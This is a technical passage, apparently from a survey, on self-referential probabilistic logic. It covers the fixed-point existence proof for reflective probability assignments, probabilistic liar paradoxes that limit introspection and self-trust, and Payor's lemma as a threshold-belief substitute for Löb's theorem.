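The same discussion produced an argument that no single world has positive probability. Take any sentence φ with positive probability, and choose a rational number p strictly between one third and two thirds of P(φ). Let E be equivalent to "φ is true, and the sentence 'φ and E' has probability below p". By the reasoning for the liar, "φ and E" has probability exactly p. E thus divides φ's probability into two parts, each smaller than two thirds of the whole. Repeating the division makes the parts arbitrarily small, and any one world lies in only one part at each stage, so its probability is 0. A P that satisfies the principle must therefore spread probability over infinitely many worlds.

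### Why such an assignment exists

So far we have assumed that some coherent P satisfies the reflection principle. The draft uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists. Fixed-point theorems give conditions under which a map must send some point to itself, or to a set that contains that point.

**The space.** List the sentences of L′. An assignment is then a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. It has three properties that the proof needs:

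- It is non-empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. T has no axioms about the new symbol, so we can interpret the symbol in that model however we like, then give probability 1 to every sentence true there and 0 to the rest.
- It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two assignments in 𝒜 is also in 𝒜. The requirements for coherence are equations such as P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and ¬ψ), and averaging preserves them.
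- It is compact. Tychonoff's theorem in topology makes the space of all assignments compact, and 𝒜 is a closed part of it, because each equation involves only a few coordinates and still holds in the limit.

For each P in 𝒜, let R_P be the set of all sentences a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b for which P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. R_P describes P completely in terms of open intervals. Define a map f by letting f(P) be the set of all assignments in 𝒜 that give probability 1 to every sentence in R_P. These assignments may differ from P. If P itself belongs to f(P), then P gives probability 1 to every sentence in its own description, which is the reflection principle.

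The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to a map that sends each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of that set. If the map has a closed graph, it sends at least one point to a subset containing that point.

Each f(P) is non-empty because R_P is consistent with T. Given any finite set of sentences from R_P, we can make them all true in a model of T by having the new symbol assign suitable rational values to the sentences they mention. By the compactness theorem, some model of T then satisfies all of R_P. Each f(P) is also convex, because any weighted average of two assignments that are certain of R_P is itself certain of R_P.

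A closed graph means that if Pₙ → P and Qₙ → Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). To check this, take any sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b in R_P. P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so Pₙ(φ) does too for all large enough n. Qₙ then gives the sentence probability 1, and so does the limit Q. If R_P used closed intervals, this step would fail, because P(φ) could lie on an endpoint while every Pₙ(φ) lay just outside the interval.

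A graph for the liar at 0.3 illustrates the whole argument. The horizontal axis shows P(G), and the vertical axis shows the values that assignments in f(P) give to G. The only possible value is 1 to the left of 0.3 and 0 to the right. At 0.3 itself, R_P doesn't specify on which side of 0.3 G's probability lies, so every value from 0 to 1 is possible and the graph has a vertical segment. The diagonal, where the two values are equal, crosses this segment at a height of 0.3. If R_P specified the exact value of P(G), the only possible value at 0.3 would be 0, so the vertical segment would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap without touching the graph.

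The proof assumes that the new symbol does not occur in T's axioms. For example, the theorem as stated in the draft covers PA only without mathematical induction on statements about P. A commenter pointed out this restriction and suggested the weaker requirement that T be consistent with R_P for every coherent P. The draft's side replied that this looked as if it would work.

### The probabilistic truth-teller

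Reflection forces the liar to have a probability of exactly 0.3. It does not force a single probability on a truth-teller, a sentence H equivalent to "H has a probability above p", where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore adapts an everyday example from Carr. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if you are at least 50% confident that you will. You will then be right whether you expect to succeed or to fail.

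The classical counterpart of H is Henkin's sentence, which is provable by Löb's theorem. The *Meditations* post was an attempt to find a probabilistic version of the theorem that would also settle H. Reflection limits P(H) to 0, p or 1. If P(H) is above p, P assigns probability 1 to its being above p, so P(H) is 1. If P(H) is below p, P assigns probability 1 to its being below p, so P(H) is 0. The post could not rule out any of these values, because its version of Löb's argument failed at a step that required P to assign probability 1 to exact statements about its own values.

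The reflection principle does not determine the probability of H, since adapting the existence proof shows that 0, p and 1 are all possible. For the value 1, we start with the assignments in 𝒜 that give H probability 1. For each such P, R_P implies that H has a probability above p, so every assignment in f(P) also gives H probability 1 and f(P) stays within this smaller set. The set is non-empty, compact and convex, so Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point inside it. The argument for 0 is the same. For the value p, we start with the assignments that give H probability p. Here R_P leaves open whether H's probability is slightly above or slightly below p, so f(P) always includes some assignments that give H exactly p. If we keep only those, the conditions of the theorem still hold.

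Reasoners that satisfy the reflection principle and agree on every axiom of T could therefore still disagree about H. One could be certain of it, another certain of its negation, and a third undecided.

### What the existence proof leaves open

The truth-teller shows that the reflection principle does not single out one assignment, and some of the assignments it allows may lead to bad decisions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post considered a liar sentence G with probability 0.1 and an agent with two options. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5, so A ought to be worth 9. Suppose the agent rates each option by its expected payoff given that it takes that option, and P gives probability 0 to its taking A. The term for this probability then differs from 0 by at most an infinitesimal, so the probability of G given that the agent takes A becomes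 a ratio of two infinitesimals, which reflection does not constrain. If the ratio is above one half, the agent rates A below B and takes B, which is consistent with the probability of 0 that P gave to its taking A.

The commenter believed that some coherent P satisfying reflection has these values. Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, tentatively concluded that the principle is too weak for agents that evaluate their actions in this way.

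The proof also provides no method for computing P, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it. No coherent assignment over PA is computable anyway. According to a reply under Yudkowsky's post, no program can meet even the weaker requirement of giving every theorem of PA a value above one half and every sentence that PA refutes a value below one half. The argument again uses a liar sentence. Suppose such a program exists, and let C be equivalent to "the program gives C a value of at most one half". The program's output is the result of a finite computation, so PA proves what it is. If the value is at most one half, PA proves C, and the value should have been above one half. If the value is above one half, PA refutes C, and the value should have been below one half. P escapes this argument because T cannot prove what P's exact values are.

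Approximating P may not be enough for an agent. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that some algorithms converge to coherent assignments in the limit, but that this guarantees little about the probabilities at any finite stage. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that finishes, however long it takes. An agent that needs probabilities because it can't run a computation will not have the output in time. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

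The theorem also does not define P in the original language L. It adds a new symbol and proves from outside that a suitable assignment exists. For some kinds of probability, a definition in the original language is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers assignments over a language that combines arithmetic with empirical vocabulary, in which the arithmetical symbols always keep their standard meaning. Every truth of arithmetic then has probability 1 and every falsehood of arithmetic has probability 0. If arithmetic could define such an assignment, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. The draft only requires P to assign probability 1 to what T proves, so this argument does not rule out a definition of P in general.

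One commenter took the missing definition as a sign that the theorem "might sneakily introduce a meta-language" and avoid the paradox that way. The commenter also noticed that the theorem was trivial as printed, because it applied the reflection principle only to sentences of L. Those sentences do not contain the new symbol, so an assignment that gave every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would have satisfied it. The reply was that a prime had been left off L′ by mistake, and that the proof established the principle for all sentences of the larger language. Those include a liar sentence at 0.5, to which P cannot give probability 0 or 1.

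This answers the charge of triviality, but only part of the complaint about the metalanguage. In L′, a single symbol applies to every sentence, including those that contain it, which Tarski's hierarchy does not allow. But we still need an outside language to state P's exact values, or to state that P obeys the reflection principle in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P must assign probability zero to the general principle and its own coherence both holding.

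The symbol also does not refer to quite the same thing as the P we describe from outside, since the two can differ by an infinitesimal. A commenter suggested that the symbol could refer to the approximations made by an agent that computes P more and more closely without ever finishing. The whole sequence of approximations is treated as a single non-standard function, and P(φ) is the ordinary number closest to that function's value for φ. The commenter called this idea "rather handwavy" and did not know whether making it precise would be useful.

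## Claims about its own reliability that a probabilistic reasoner cannot make

The diagonal lemma still holds in a probabilistic setting, even though Löb's theorem does not carry over. A theory with arithmetic and a symbol for its own probabilities therefore contains sentences about their own probability, and these sentences refute several principles that look like modest claims of self-knowledge. Most of the refutations use the probabilistic liar with its threshold set at 1, a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has a probability below 1".

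A theory that obeys exact necessitation cannot consistently assume that whatever has probability 1 is true. Suppose a theory has every conditional B_1(φ) → φ as an axiom and, by exact necessitation, proves B_1(φ) whenever it proves φ. If G had probability 1, G would be true, and so would not have probability 1. The theory therefore proves that G's probability is below 1. This is equivalent to G, so the theory also proves G. By necessitation, it then proves that G has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

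Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb call this the Kaplan–Montague paradox in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2023), the published version of the paper on RKf. They keep necessitation and give up the conditionals. Necessitation approximates the standard probability axiom that necessary truths have probability 1. The conditionals would follow if only necessary truths had probability 1, but most theorists reject that principle because it seems reasonable to be certain of a simple observation that could have turned out otherwise.

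RKf does keep the conditionals for sentences of pure arithmetic, which do not contain the probability symbol. One of its axioms says that such a sentence is true exactly when its probability is 1, so RKf gives every sentence of pure arithmetic a probability of 0 or 1. The reasoner it describes therefore has no uncertainty about the digits of π, so the limits on what it can prove about itself do not come from a lack of computing power.

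### Certainty about everything it proves

As noted earlier, no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general claim "whatever I prove has probability 1". To see why, let S be an extension with recognisable axioms, and suppose S proves the general claim. S then proves each of these lines:

1. □⊥ → B_1(⊥), which is the general claim applied to the contradiction ⊥.
2. ¬B_1(⊥), because ⊥ has probability 0.
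3. ¬□⊥, from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is the consistency of S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

Weakening the general claim does not help. If S proved that each of its theorems has a probability of at least one in a million, the same three-line argument would apply, because S can also prove that ⊥ has a probability below one in a million.

Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the general claim ought to be true of any reasonable S. One could add it to S as an axiom, but the claim would then be about S, not about the stronger theory that results. The classical ladder T₀, T₁, T₂ works the same way, with each theory after T₀ asserting the reliability of the one below it.

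They leave open whether a consistent extension S of RKf could prove a conditional version: φ has probability 1 given that S proves φ, provided that "S proves φ" has positive probability. RKf's axioms appear to rule this out. Let φ be ⊥. Since ⊥ has probability 0 under any condition, S can satisfy the principle only if "S proves ⊥" has probability 0. S would therefore prove that its own consistency has probability 1. But the consistency of S is a sentence of pure arithmetic, and an RKf axiom makes probability 1 equivalent to truth for such sentences. S would then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. The question stays open for theories without that axiom, which might assign probability 1 to their consistency without being able to prove it.

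### Exact introspection

The liar argument against exact introspection at probability 1, the axiom B_1(φ) → B_1(B_1(φ)), takes seven lines in RKf:

1. B_1(G) → ¬G, by the choice of G.
2. B_1(B_1(G)) → B_1(¬G), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. B_1(G) → B_1(B_1(G)), by introspection.
4. B_1(G) → B_1(¬G), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬B_1(G), because G and ¬G cannot both have probability 1.
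6. G, from line 5.
7. B_1(G), from line 6 by necessitation, which contradicts line 5.

Cieśliński and colleagues prove only this case. The argument also works for threshold beliefs, although their paper does not include the following derivation. Let p be any value above 1/2, and suppose a theory like RKf has the axiom B_p(φ) → B_p(B_p(φ)) for every φ. Let G_p be a sentence equivalent to "G_p has a probability below p". Then ¬G_p is equivalent to B_p(G_p), so the two have the same probability.

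Suppose G_p has probability at least p. By introspection, B_p(G_p) also has probability at least p, and hence so does ¬G_p. The probabilities of G_p and ¬G_p therefore add up to at least 2p, which is more than 1. Since this is impossible, the theory proves that G_p has probability below p. This statement is equivalent to G_p, so the theory proves G_p, and by necessitation G_p has probability 1, which is not below p.

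If p is exactly 1/2, the argument fails, because G_p and ¬G_p can both have probability 1/2. More generally, the same steps lead to a contradiction if the reasoner must be confident to degree q that φ has a probability of at least p whenever it does, and p + q is greater than 1. For example, a reasoner cannot have an axiom that whenever it gives a sentence a probability of at least 0.2, it is 90 per cent sure that it does. Armstrong's version of introspection avoids the contradiction because of its margin δ. It makes the reasoner confident only that G_p has a probability of at least p − δ, which is not equivalent to ¬G_p.

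In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter describes a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Caie. Whenever Caie's reasoner gives a sentence φ a probability of at least 0.5, it is more than 50 per cent confident that it does so, and likewise when the probability is below 0.5. If the liar at one half has a probability of at least 0.5, its negation therefore has a probability above 0.5. If the liar has a probability below 0.5, the liar itself has a probability above 0.5. Both cases are impossible. Caie's argument does not require the reasoner to be able to prove that it has this kind of introspection, whereas the argument for B_p does, because it applies necessitation to a sentence derived from the introspection axiom.

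Cieśliński and colleagues note that the seven-line proof rules out exact introspection at probability 1 as an axiom, but that such introspection may still be true of some reasoners. For such a reasoner, we could follow the argument up to line 6 and conclude that G is true. We could not then infer that the reasoner is certain of G, because necessitation applies only to what the reasoner's own theory proves. Cieśliński and colleagues suggest treating empirical facts similarly, as extra premises that we can use in an argument even if they don't have probability 1.

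Two related principles about the absence of certainty also fail as axioms:

- *If φ has a probability below 1, it is certain that it does.* If G's probability were below 1, this would be certain, and so G would be certain. The theory therefore proves that G has probability 1. This is equivalent to ¬G, so by necessitation ¬G also has probability 1.
- *If it is certain that φ has a probability below 1, then it does.* If G had probability 1, it would be certain that G's probability is below 1, and by this principle it would be. The theory therefore proves that G's probability is below 1. This is equivalent to G, so by necessitation G has probability 1.

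Cieśliński and colleagues show that one principle of this kind can be added to RKf without making it inconsistent. It is the converse of the introspection axiom: if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain. A reasoner that obeys this principle is never fully confident that it is certain of something when it isn't, but it can be certain of something without being certain that it is. Cieśliński and colleagues see this as agreeing with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues on other grounds that we are not always in a position to know our own mental states.

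### Deferring to one's own probabilities

People often treat someone else's probability as a guide to their own. If a reliable forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, a listener with no other information might adopt the same figure. In the 1980s, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should defer in this way to their own future probabilities:

Given that my probability for φ tomorrow will be a, φ has probability a today.

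He called the version in which both probabilities are held at the same time "uncontroversial". This version reads "given that my probability for φ is a, φ has probability a", and it applies whenever the condition has positive probability. Cieśliński and colleagues show that this version is inconsistent with RKf.

The proof applies the principle with φ = G and a = 1. If "G has probability 1" had positive probability, the principle would require G to have probability 1 conditional on that statement. But the statement is equivalent to ¬G, and G has probability 0 given ¬G. So "G has probability 1" has probability 0, which means that ¬G has probability 0 and G has probability 1. Since the theory has now proved that G has probability 1, "G has probability 1" must itself have probability 1 by necessitation, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

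Van Fraassen's original principle already had critics. In David Christensen's example, someone expects to take a drug tomorrow that will make them confident that they can fly. They should not conclude now that, if they become confident, they will probably be able to fly. Self-reference causes a different problem, even for an agent that expects no drug and no new evidence. An agent whose theory includes van Fraassen's principle cannot be certain that its probabilities will stay the same.

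To see this, let F be equivalent to "my probability for F tomorrow will be below 1". Then ¬F is equivalent to "my probability for F tomorrow will be 1". If ¬F had a positive probability today, the principle would require F to have probability 1 given ¬F, which is impossible. The agent therefore proves that F has probability 1 today, and by necessitation it is certain of this. If it were also certain that its probabilities will not change, it would be certain that F will have probability 1 tomorrow, and so certain of ¬F, which contradicts ¬F having probability 0.

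The result applies directly to successors. An agent that hands over to an exact copy of itself might want both to defer to the copy and to be certain that the copy will have the agent's present probabilities. It cannot do both if it defers exactly as van Fraassen recommends.

Campbell-Moore considers a version that uses intervals, in which my current probability for φ, given that my later probability for φ lies between a and b inclusive, must also lie in that range. Cieśliński and colleagues cite her proof that this version is also inconsistent with RKf. The contradiction arises for any expert whose probabilities the language can describe, and it comes from a sentence E that is equivalent to "the expert gives E a probability below 1/2".

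- Suppose the agent gives ¬E a positive probability. Given ¬E, the expert's probability for E is between 1/2 and 1, so the agent's conditional probability for E should be at least 1/2. But it is 0.
- Suppose the agent gives ¬E probability 0. The agent is then certain of E, and so certain that the expert's probability for E is between 0 and 1/2. Conditioning on this changes nothing, so the agent's probability for E is still 1, when it should be at most 1/2.

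The contradiction arises whether the expert is the agent itself, a successor or an unrelated forecaster. It comes from the sharp boundary at 1/2, and replacing that boundary with a gradual one avoids the contradiction. A later form of self-trust does this for logical inductors, which are computable processes that keep improving the probabilities they assign to sentences.

Even a small amount of deference can be too much. Schechter considers ideally rational probabilities and the following principle:

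The conjunction "A, and A has probability 0" has probability 0.

The principle resembles Moore's paradox. It is irrational to believe "it is raining, and I don't believe that it is raining", and it also seems irrational to give any credence to "it is raining, and the rational probability of rain is 0". In orthodox probability theory, the principle is equivalent to deference with a = 0, and it follows from weaker forms of deference that philosophers have proposed as repairs.

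Let Z be equivalent to "Z has probability 0". By the principle, the conjunction of Z with "Z has probability 0" has probability 0. Both halves of this conjunction are equivalent to Z, so Z has probability 0. Since that statement is equivalent to Z, we have proved Z, and its probability should not be 0. Apart from the principle, the argument uses only elementary facts about conjunction, the rule that provably equivalent sentences both have probability 0 if either does, and a weak form of necessitation. It does not use the law of excluded middle or proof by contradiction, which some logicians blame for the ordinary liar paradox.

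### What the 2013 assignment cannot be certain of

The assignment P from MIRI's 2013 draft satisfies some of the principles above. For example, the draft's reflection principle implies that whenever a sentence has probability below 1, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Adding this condition to RKf as an axiom leads to a contradiction, as G shows. The contradiction does not arise for P, because P has to satisfy the condition but need not assign probability 1 to the statement that it does.

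P is nevertheless certain of G, which is false. As noted earlier, the reflection principle forces P(G) to be 1, and G is equivalent to the claim that P(G) is below 1.

If P is viewed as a probability distribution over worlds, G's probability is infinitesimally below 1 in almost every world. P is certain that G's probability is less than 1 and gives probability 0 to its being at least 1, although it is actually 1. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a commenter and one of the draft's co-authors described this as a surplus of strict inequalities and a shortage of weak ones. The co-author saw this mismatch as the trick that keeps the two kinds of statement from contradicting each other.

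P's certainty of G also prevents it from being certain of both its own coherence and the general form of its reflection principle. Let R be the sentence "for every φ and every rational number q, if φ's probability is strictly above q, then the statement that it is above q has probability 1, and likewise for below". Let C be the sentence "the symbol P is coherent", which implies that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability. Suppose G, R and C are all true in some world.

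1. Since G is true, the symbol P gives G a value below 1.
2. By R, it gives the sentence "G has a probability below 1" the value 1.
3. By C, it gives G the same value, because the two sentences are equivalent.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, so no world contains all three. Since G is true in almost every world, R and C are true together only in a set of worlds with probability 0. The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reaches the same conclusion. P could still assign probability 1 to R alone, but only if it also assigned probability 1 to the claim that its symbol gives different probabilities to G and to a sentence provably equivalent to G.

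Slightly lowering the probability that R requires does not help. Suppose R requires a probability of at least 0.99, rather than 1, for facts about strict inequalities. Replace G with the liar at 0.99, to which P gives a probability of exactly 0.99. In each world where this liar is true, the same three lines derive a contradiction from the relaxed principle and C. P can therefore give at most a 1 per cent chance to the relaxed principle and C holding together. If R requires 0.999, the limit is 0.1 per cent. This argument does not apply if R is relaxed by widening its bounds, as in Armstrong's form of introspection.

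Suppose the agent at the reservoir reasons with P and considers a successor that uses the same P. The successor will be coherent, and it will know its own probabilities as accurately as the reflection principle guarantees. But the agent gives probability 0 to the claim that both properties hold in general.

P also satisfies Schechter's principle for every sentence A, including Z. If A has positive probability, P is certain that it does, so "A has probability 0" has probability 0. If A has probability 0, so does any conjunction that contains it. P avoids the contradiction because it cannot be certain both of the principle for Z and that the symbol for P gives equivalent sentences the same probability. If it were certain of both, it would be certain of Z, to which it gives probability 0.

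### What each system gives up

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, faced a similar choice for the non-probabilistic logics of knowledge and belief that are widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In the most common logic of belief, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ (introspection), and no agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach argues that a logic of human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences, since people can understand them. Introspection then meets the last condition for Löb's proof, so Löb's theorem holds for belief.

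This quickly leads to inconsistency. The logic proves that the agent does not believe ⊥, and so proves "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥". The agent believes this conditional by necessitation, and therefore believes ⊥ by Löb's theorem. Armstrong used the first step to refute the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. A probabilistic reasoner with inexact introspection can take that step safely, because Löb's theorem does not hold for its beliefs.

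Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop the introspection axiom. In its place, the stronger logic requires that when an agent believes φ, its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. If the agent instead had to believe that it does know φ, it would also have to believe that it believes φ, since knowledge implies belief. This would restore the introspection axiom.

Both logics keep necessitation for knowledge and the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with self-referential sentences, these two principles produce the Kaplan–Montague paradox. The paradox uses a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves the sentence, and by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The Löb-safe logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they are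 still inconsistent once they contain the self-referential sentences that motivated them. Ahrenbach's soundness proofs do not reveal this inconsistency because they concern only the modal axioms.

One can also keep introspection and weaken necessitation. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) keeps the truth-predicate version of introspection described earlier, but its intervals leave some truths of logic without probability 1.

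The table compares the four approaches.

| System | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| RKf, by Cieśliński and colleagues | Exact necessitation and a single probability for each sentence | Exact introspection, and a proof that everything it proves has probability 1 |
| The 2013 assignment P | Certainty of every theorem of T, and introspection for open intervals | Exact introspection, and certainty that it is coherent and obeys its reflection principle in general |
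| Campbell-Moore's intervals | Exact introspection, stated with a truth predicate | Necessitation for some sentences, and a single probability for each sentence |
| Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics (no probabilities) | Necessitation, and the truth of whatever is known | Introspection, although the liar still makes them inconsistent |

### How a rational agent should respond to the liar

These systems show which combinations of principles are consistent. Philosophers have also asked what a rational agent should believe about a sentence such as "I give this sentence a probability below one half", since any precise probability the agent assigns appears to give it a reason to assign a different one.

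Caie takes the sentence as evidence against probabilism, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. If an agent can know its own beliefs, and this knowledge conflicts with those laws, perhaps rationality does not require the agent to obey them. Campbell-Moore reports that Caie also argues that the traditional arguments for probabilism need modification once sentences can refer to their own probabilities, and that the modified arguments no longer support probabilism.

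One of those arguments is that coherent beliefs are more accurate. Suppose we measure an agent's inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each probability it assigns and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then adding the results. An agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the liar at one half makes that sentence false. If the agent is coherent, it also assigns 0.5 to the negation, so its total inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest a coherent agent can achieve. An incoherent agent that assigns 0.5 to the liar and 1 to its negation has a total inaccuracy of 0.25, because the negation is true and adds nothing to the total.

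Campbell-Moore thinks the fault lies in how we state introspection, so she means her truth-predicate version as a reply to Caie. She counts the 2013 draft, which keeps the laws of probability and makes introspection approximate, as another reply. Like Alice's promotion, another of her examples shows how easily self-referential sentences arise. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark applies to itself, although he did not intend it to and no one could tell from its wording alone.

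In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends suspending judgment about the liar sentence. The sentence is difficult because the agent's degree of belief in it is evidence about whether it is true, as with Alice and her promotion. Bowen represents suspended judgment with imprecise credences, which use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. This weakens the demand for coherence in a principled way, because suspending judgment is a definite attitude rather than a failure to form one.

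A new sentence can then cause a problem by referring to the suspension of judgment itself. Philosophers call this a revenge problem because it uses a proposed solution to construct another paradox. Bowen responds that it can be indeterminate which attitude the agent has. Bowen treats both problems as cases of indeterminacy and argues that more than one attitude towards such cases can be rational.

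Schechter is less confident that any response is satisfactory. Restricting the principle about probability 0 to sentences that have rational probabilities means accepting that some apparently meaningful sentences have none. A hierarchy of probability symbols, like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, leaves no single probability function that behaves normally across the whole language. Accepting that Z both has and does not have probability 0 does not resolve a related paradox of his, modelled on Curry's, which gives every sentence probability 1. One could also deny that "A and A" is equivalent to A, but that equivalence is among the simplest principles of logic. Schechter thinks rejecting the principle about probability 0 altogether may be the best option, although this seems to him close to giving up on finding any acceptable principle that links rational beliefs to beliefs about what is rational.

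## Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem that survives

Löb's theorem limits self-trust, but it is also useful in a branch of game theory where the players are programs that can read each other's source code. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, changing one character in one copy ends the cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses a less brittle program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

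Let E be the sentence "both players cooperate", where both players are FairBots. If E is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate. Arithmetic can prove this implication, □E → E, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski notes that the failure of Löb's theorem for probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle, but that it also seemed to rule out this kind of cooperation between agents that reason with probabilities. He found a possible substitute for the theorem in a lemma that Critch had published a few weeks earlier.

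### Six lines without a self-referential sentence

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, credits the lemma to James Payor:

If T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

Demski calls □φ → φ reliability and □(□φ → φ) trust, so the premise is that trust implies φ. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) applies this to a group of people, where φ is "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if it will cooperate whenever it verifies that it will. The premise becomes that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

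The whole proof is:

1. φ → (□φ → φ), a truth of logic.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ, by assumption.
4. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's proof also needs the third derivability condition (□φ → □□φ) and a sentence built with the diagonal lemma. For cooperating programs, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) paraphrases that sentence as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Payor's lemma doesn't need this sentence, because its premise already connects φ with beliefs about φ. Critch estimates that a proof of group cooperation takes about six lines with Payor's lemma, compared with about eighteen if it starts by proving Löb's theorem.

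Payor's lemma needs a stronger premise than Löb's theorem. Lines 1 to 4 show that any theory that proves Payor's premise also proves Löb's premise, □φ → φ. For provability the two premises are equivalent, since PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so Payor's lemma adds no new theorems there. The premises can differ when □ has another meaning. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", then □φ → φ holds for every φ, and Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable. Payor's lemma does not have this problem. The agent can know that □φ → φ, so Payor's premise is provable only if φ is.

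### The version for threshold belief

Demski replaces □ with B_p throughout:

If the system proves B_p(B_p(φ) → φ) → φ, then it proves φ.

His proof needs two rules:

- Necessitation: if the system proves φ, it proves that φ has probability 1, and so it proves B_p(φ).
- Weak distribution: if the system proves φ → ψ, it proves that ψ is at least as probable as φ, and so it proves B_p(φ) → B_p(ψ).

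Demski defines threshold belief as a probability strictly above p, but the proof is the same for "at least p". The six lines still hold, and only line 2 needs a new justification, which is that it follows from line 1 by weak distribution.

The original proof used full distribution there, but that rule fails when every belief must meet the same threshold. For example, let φ be "a fair ten-sided die does not show 1" and ψ be "the die shows neither 1 nor 2". Then φ has probability 0.9, and so does φ → ψ, which is false only if the die shows 2, but ψ has probability 0.8.

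Line 2 avoids this loss because φ → (B_p(φ) → φ) is a logical truth. This conditional has probability 1, so B_p(φ) → φ is at least as probable as φ. The proof also doesn't require the reasoner to know its own probabilities, so the inexact introspection that stopped Löb's proof doesn't affect this one.

Armstrong's counterexample to a probabilistic Löb's theorem does not affect the lemma either. The counterexample relied on a consistent system being able to prove B_0.9(⊥) → ⊥. By necessitation, the system then proves that this conditional has probability at least 0.9. If it also proved Payor's premise for ⊥, it would prove ⊥, so a consistent system never proves that premise.

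### Whether the axioms are consistent

Demski opened his post with the words "too good to be true?" and asked readers to check his mathematics. His doubts were about the axioms. The two rules are consistent, because they allow a reasoner to give every sentence probability 1, but nobody wants such a reasoner. He therefore proposed a fuller set:

- If the system proves φ, it proves P(φ) = 1.
- If the system refutes φ, it proves P(φ) = 0.
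- If the system proves φ → ψ, it proves P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).
- The system proves P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ or ψ).

He left open whether this set of axioms is consistent. The axioms let the system prove facts about probabilities that apply to those same facts, so a liar sentence might produce a contradiction. The 2013 MIRI draft did not settle the question, because it concerns a reasoner's knowledge of its own probability values, while the lemma requires knowledge of the rules those values obey.

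In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) claimed that the draft did settle the question. He argued that because the draft's assignment P exists, deriving Demski's two rules for P would be enough. His derivation treats "P gives φ probability 1" and "T proves φ" as interchangeable. Demski replied that they are not. The sentence G, equivalent to "G has a probability below 1", has probability 1 under P but is neither true nor provable. In a note dated 10/24, Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and said readers should not take it literally, though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

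Reading "the system proves φ" as "P assigns φ probability 1" everywhere does not save the claim. Under this reading, necessitation holds for every p below 1, by the draft's reflection principle, but weak distribution does not. Kumar's argument for weak distribution assumes that if P(φ) is at most p, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is not above p. But if P(φ) is exactly p, reflection leaves open on which side of p the value lies.

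This case is enough to refute the lemma for some of the draft's assignments, although the discussion under Kumar's post did not reach the following example. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K that T proves equivalent to B_0.9(J), where J is the conditional B_0.9(K) → K. One half of this equivalence is Payor's premise for K, so T proves the premise and P is certain of it. Now suppose that P gives K and J a probability of exactly 0.9 each, and picture P as a distribution over worlds:

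- In 90 per cent of the worlds, the symbol for P gives J a value of at least 0.9. K is therefore true, and so is J.
- In the other 10 per cent, the symbol gives J slightly less than 0.9 and K slightly more. K is therefore false. J is false too, because B_0.9(K) is true and K is not.

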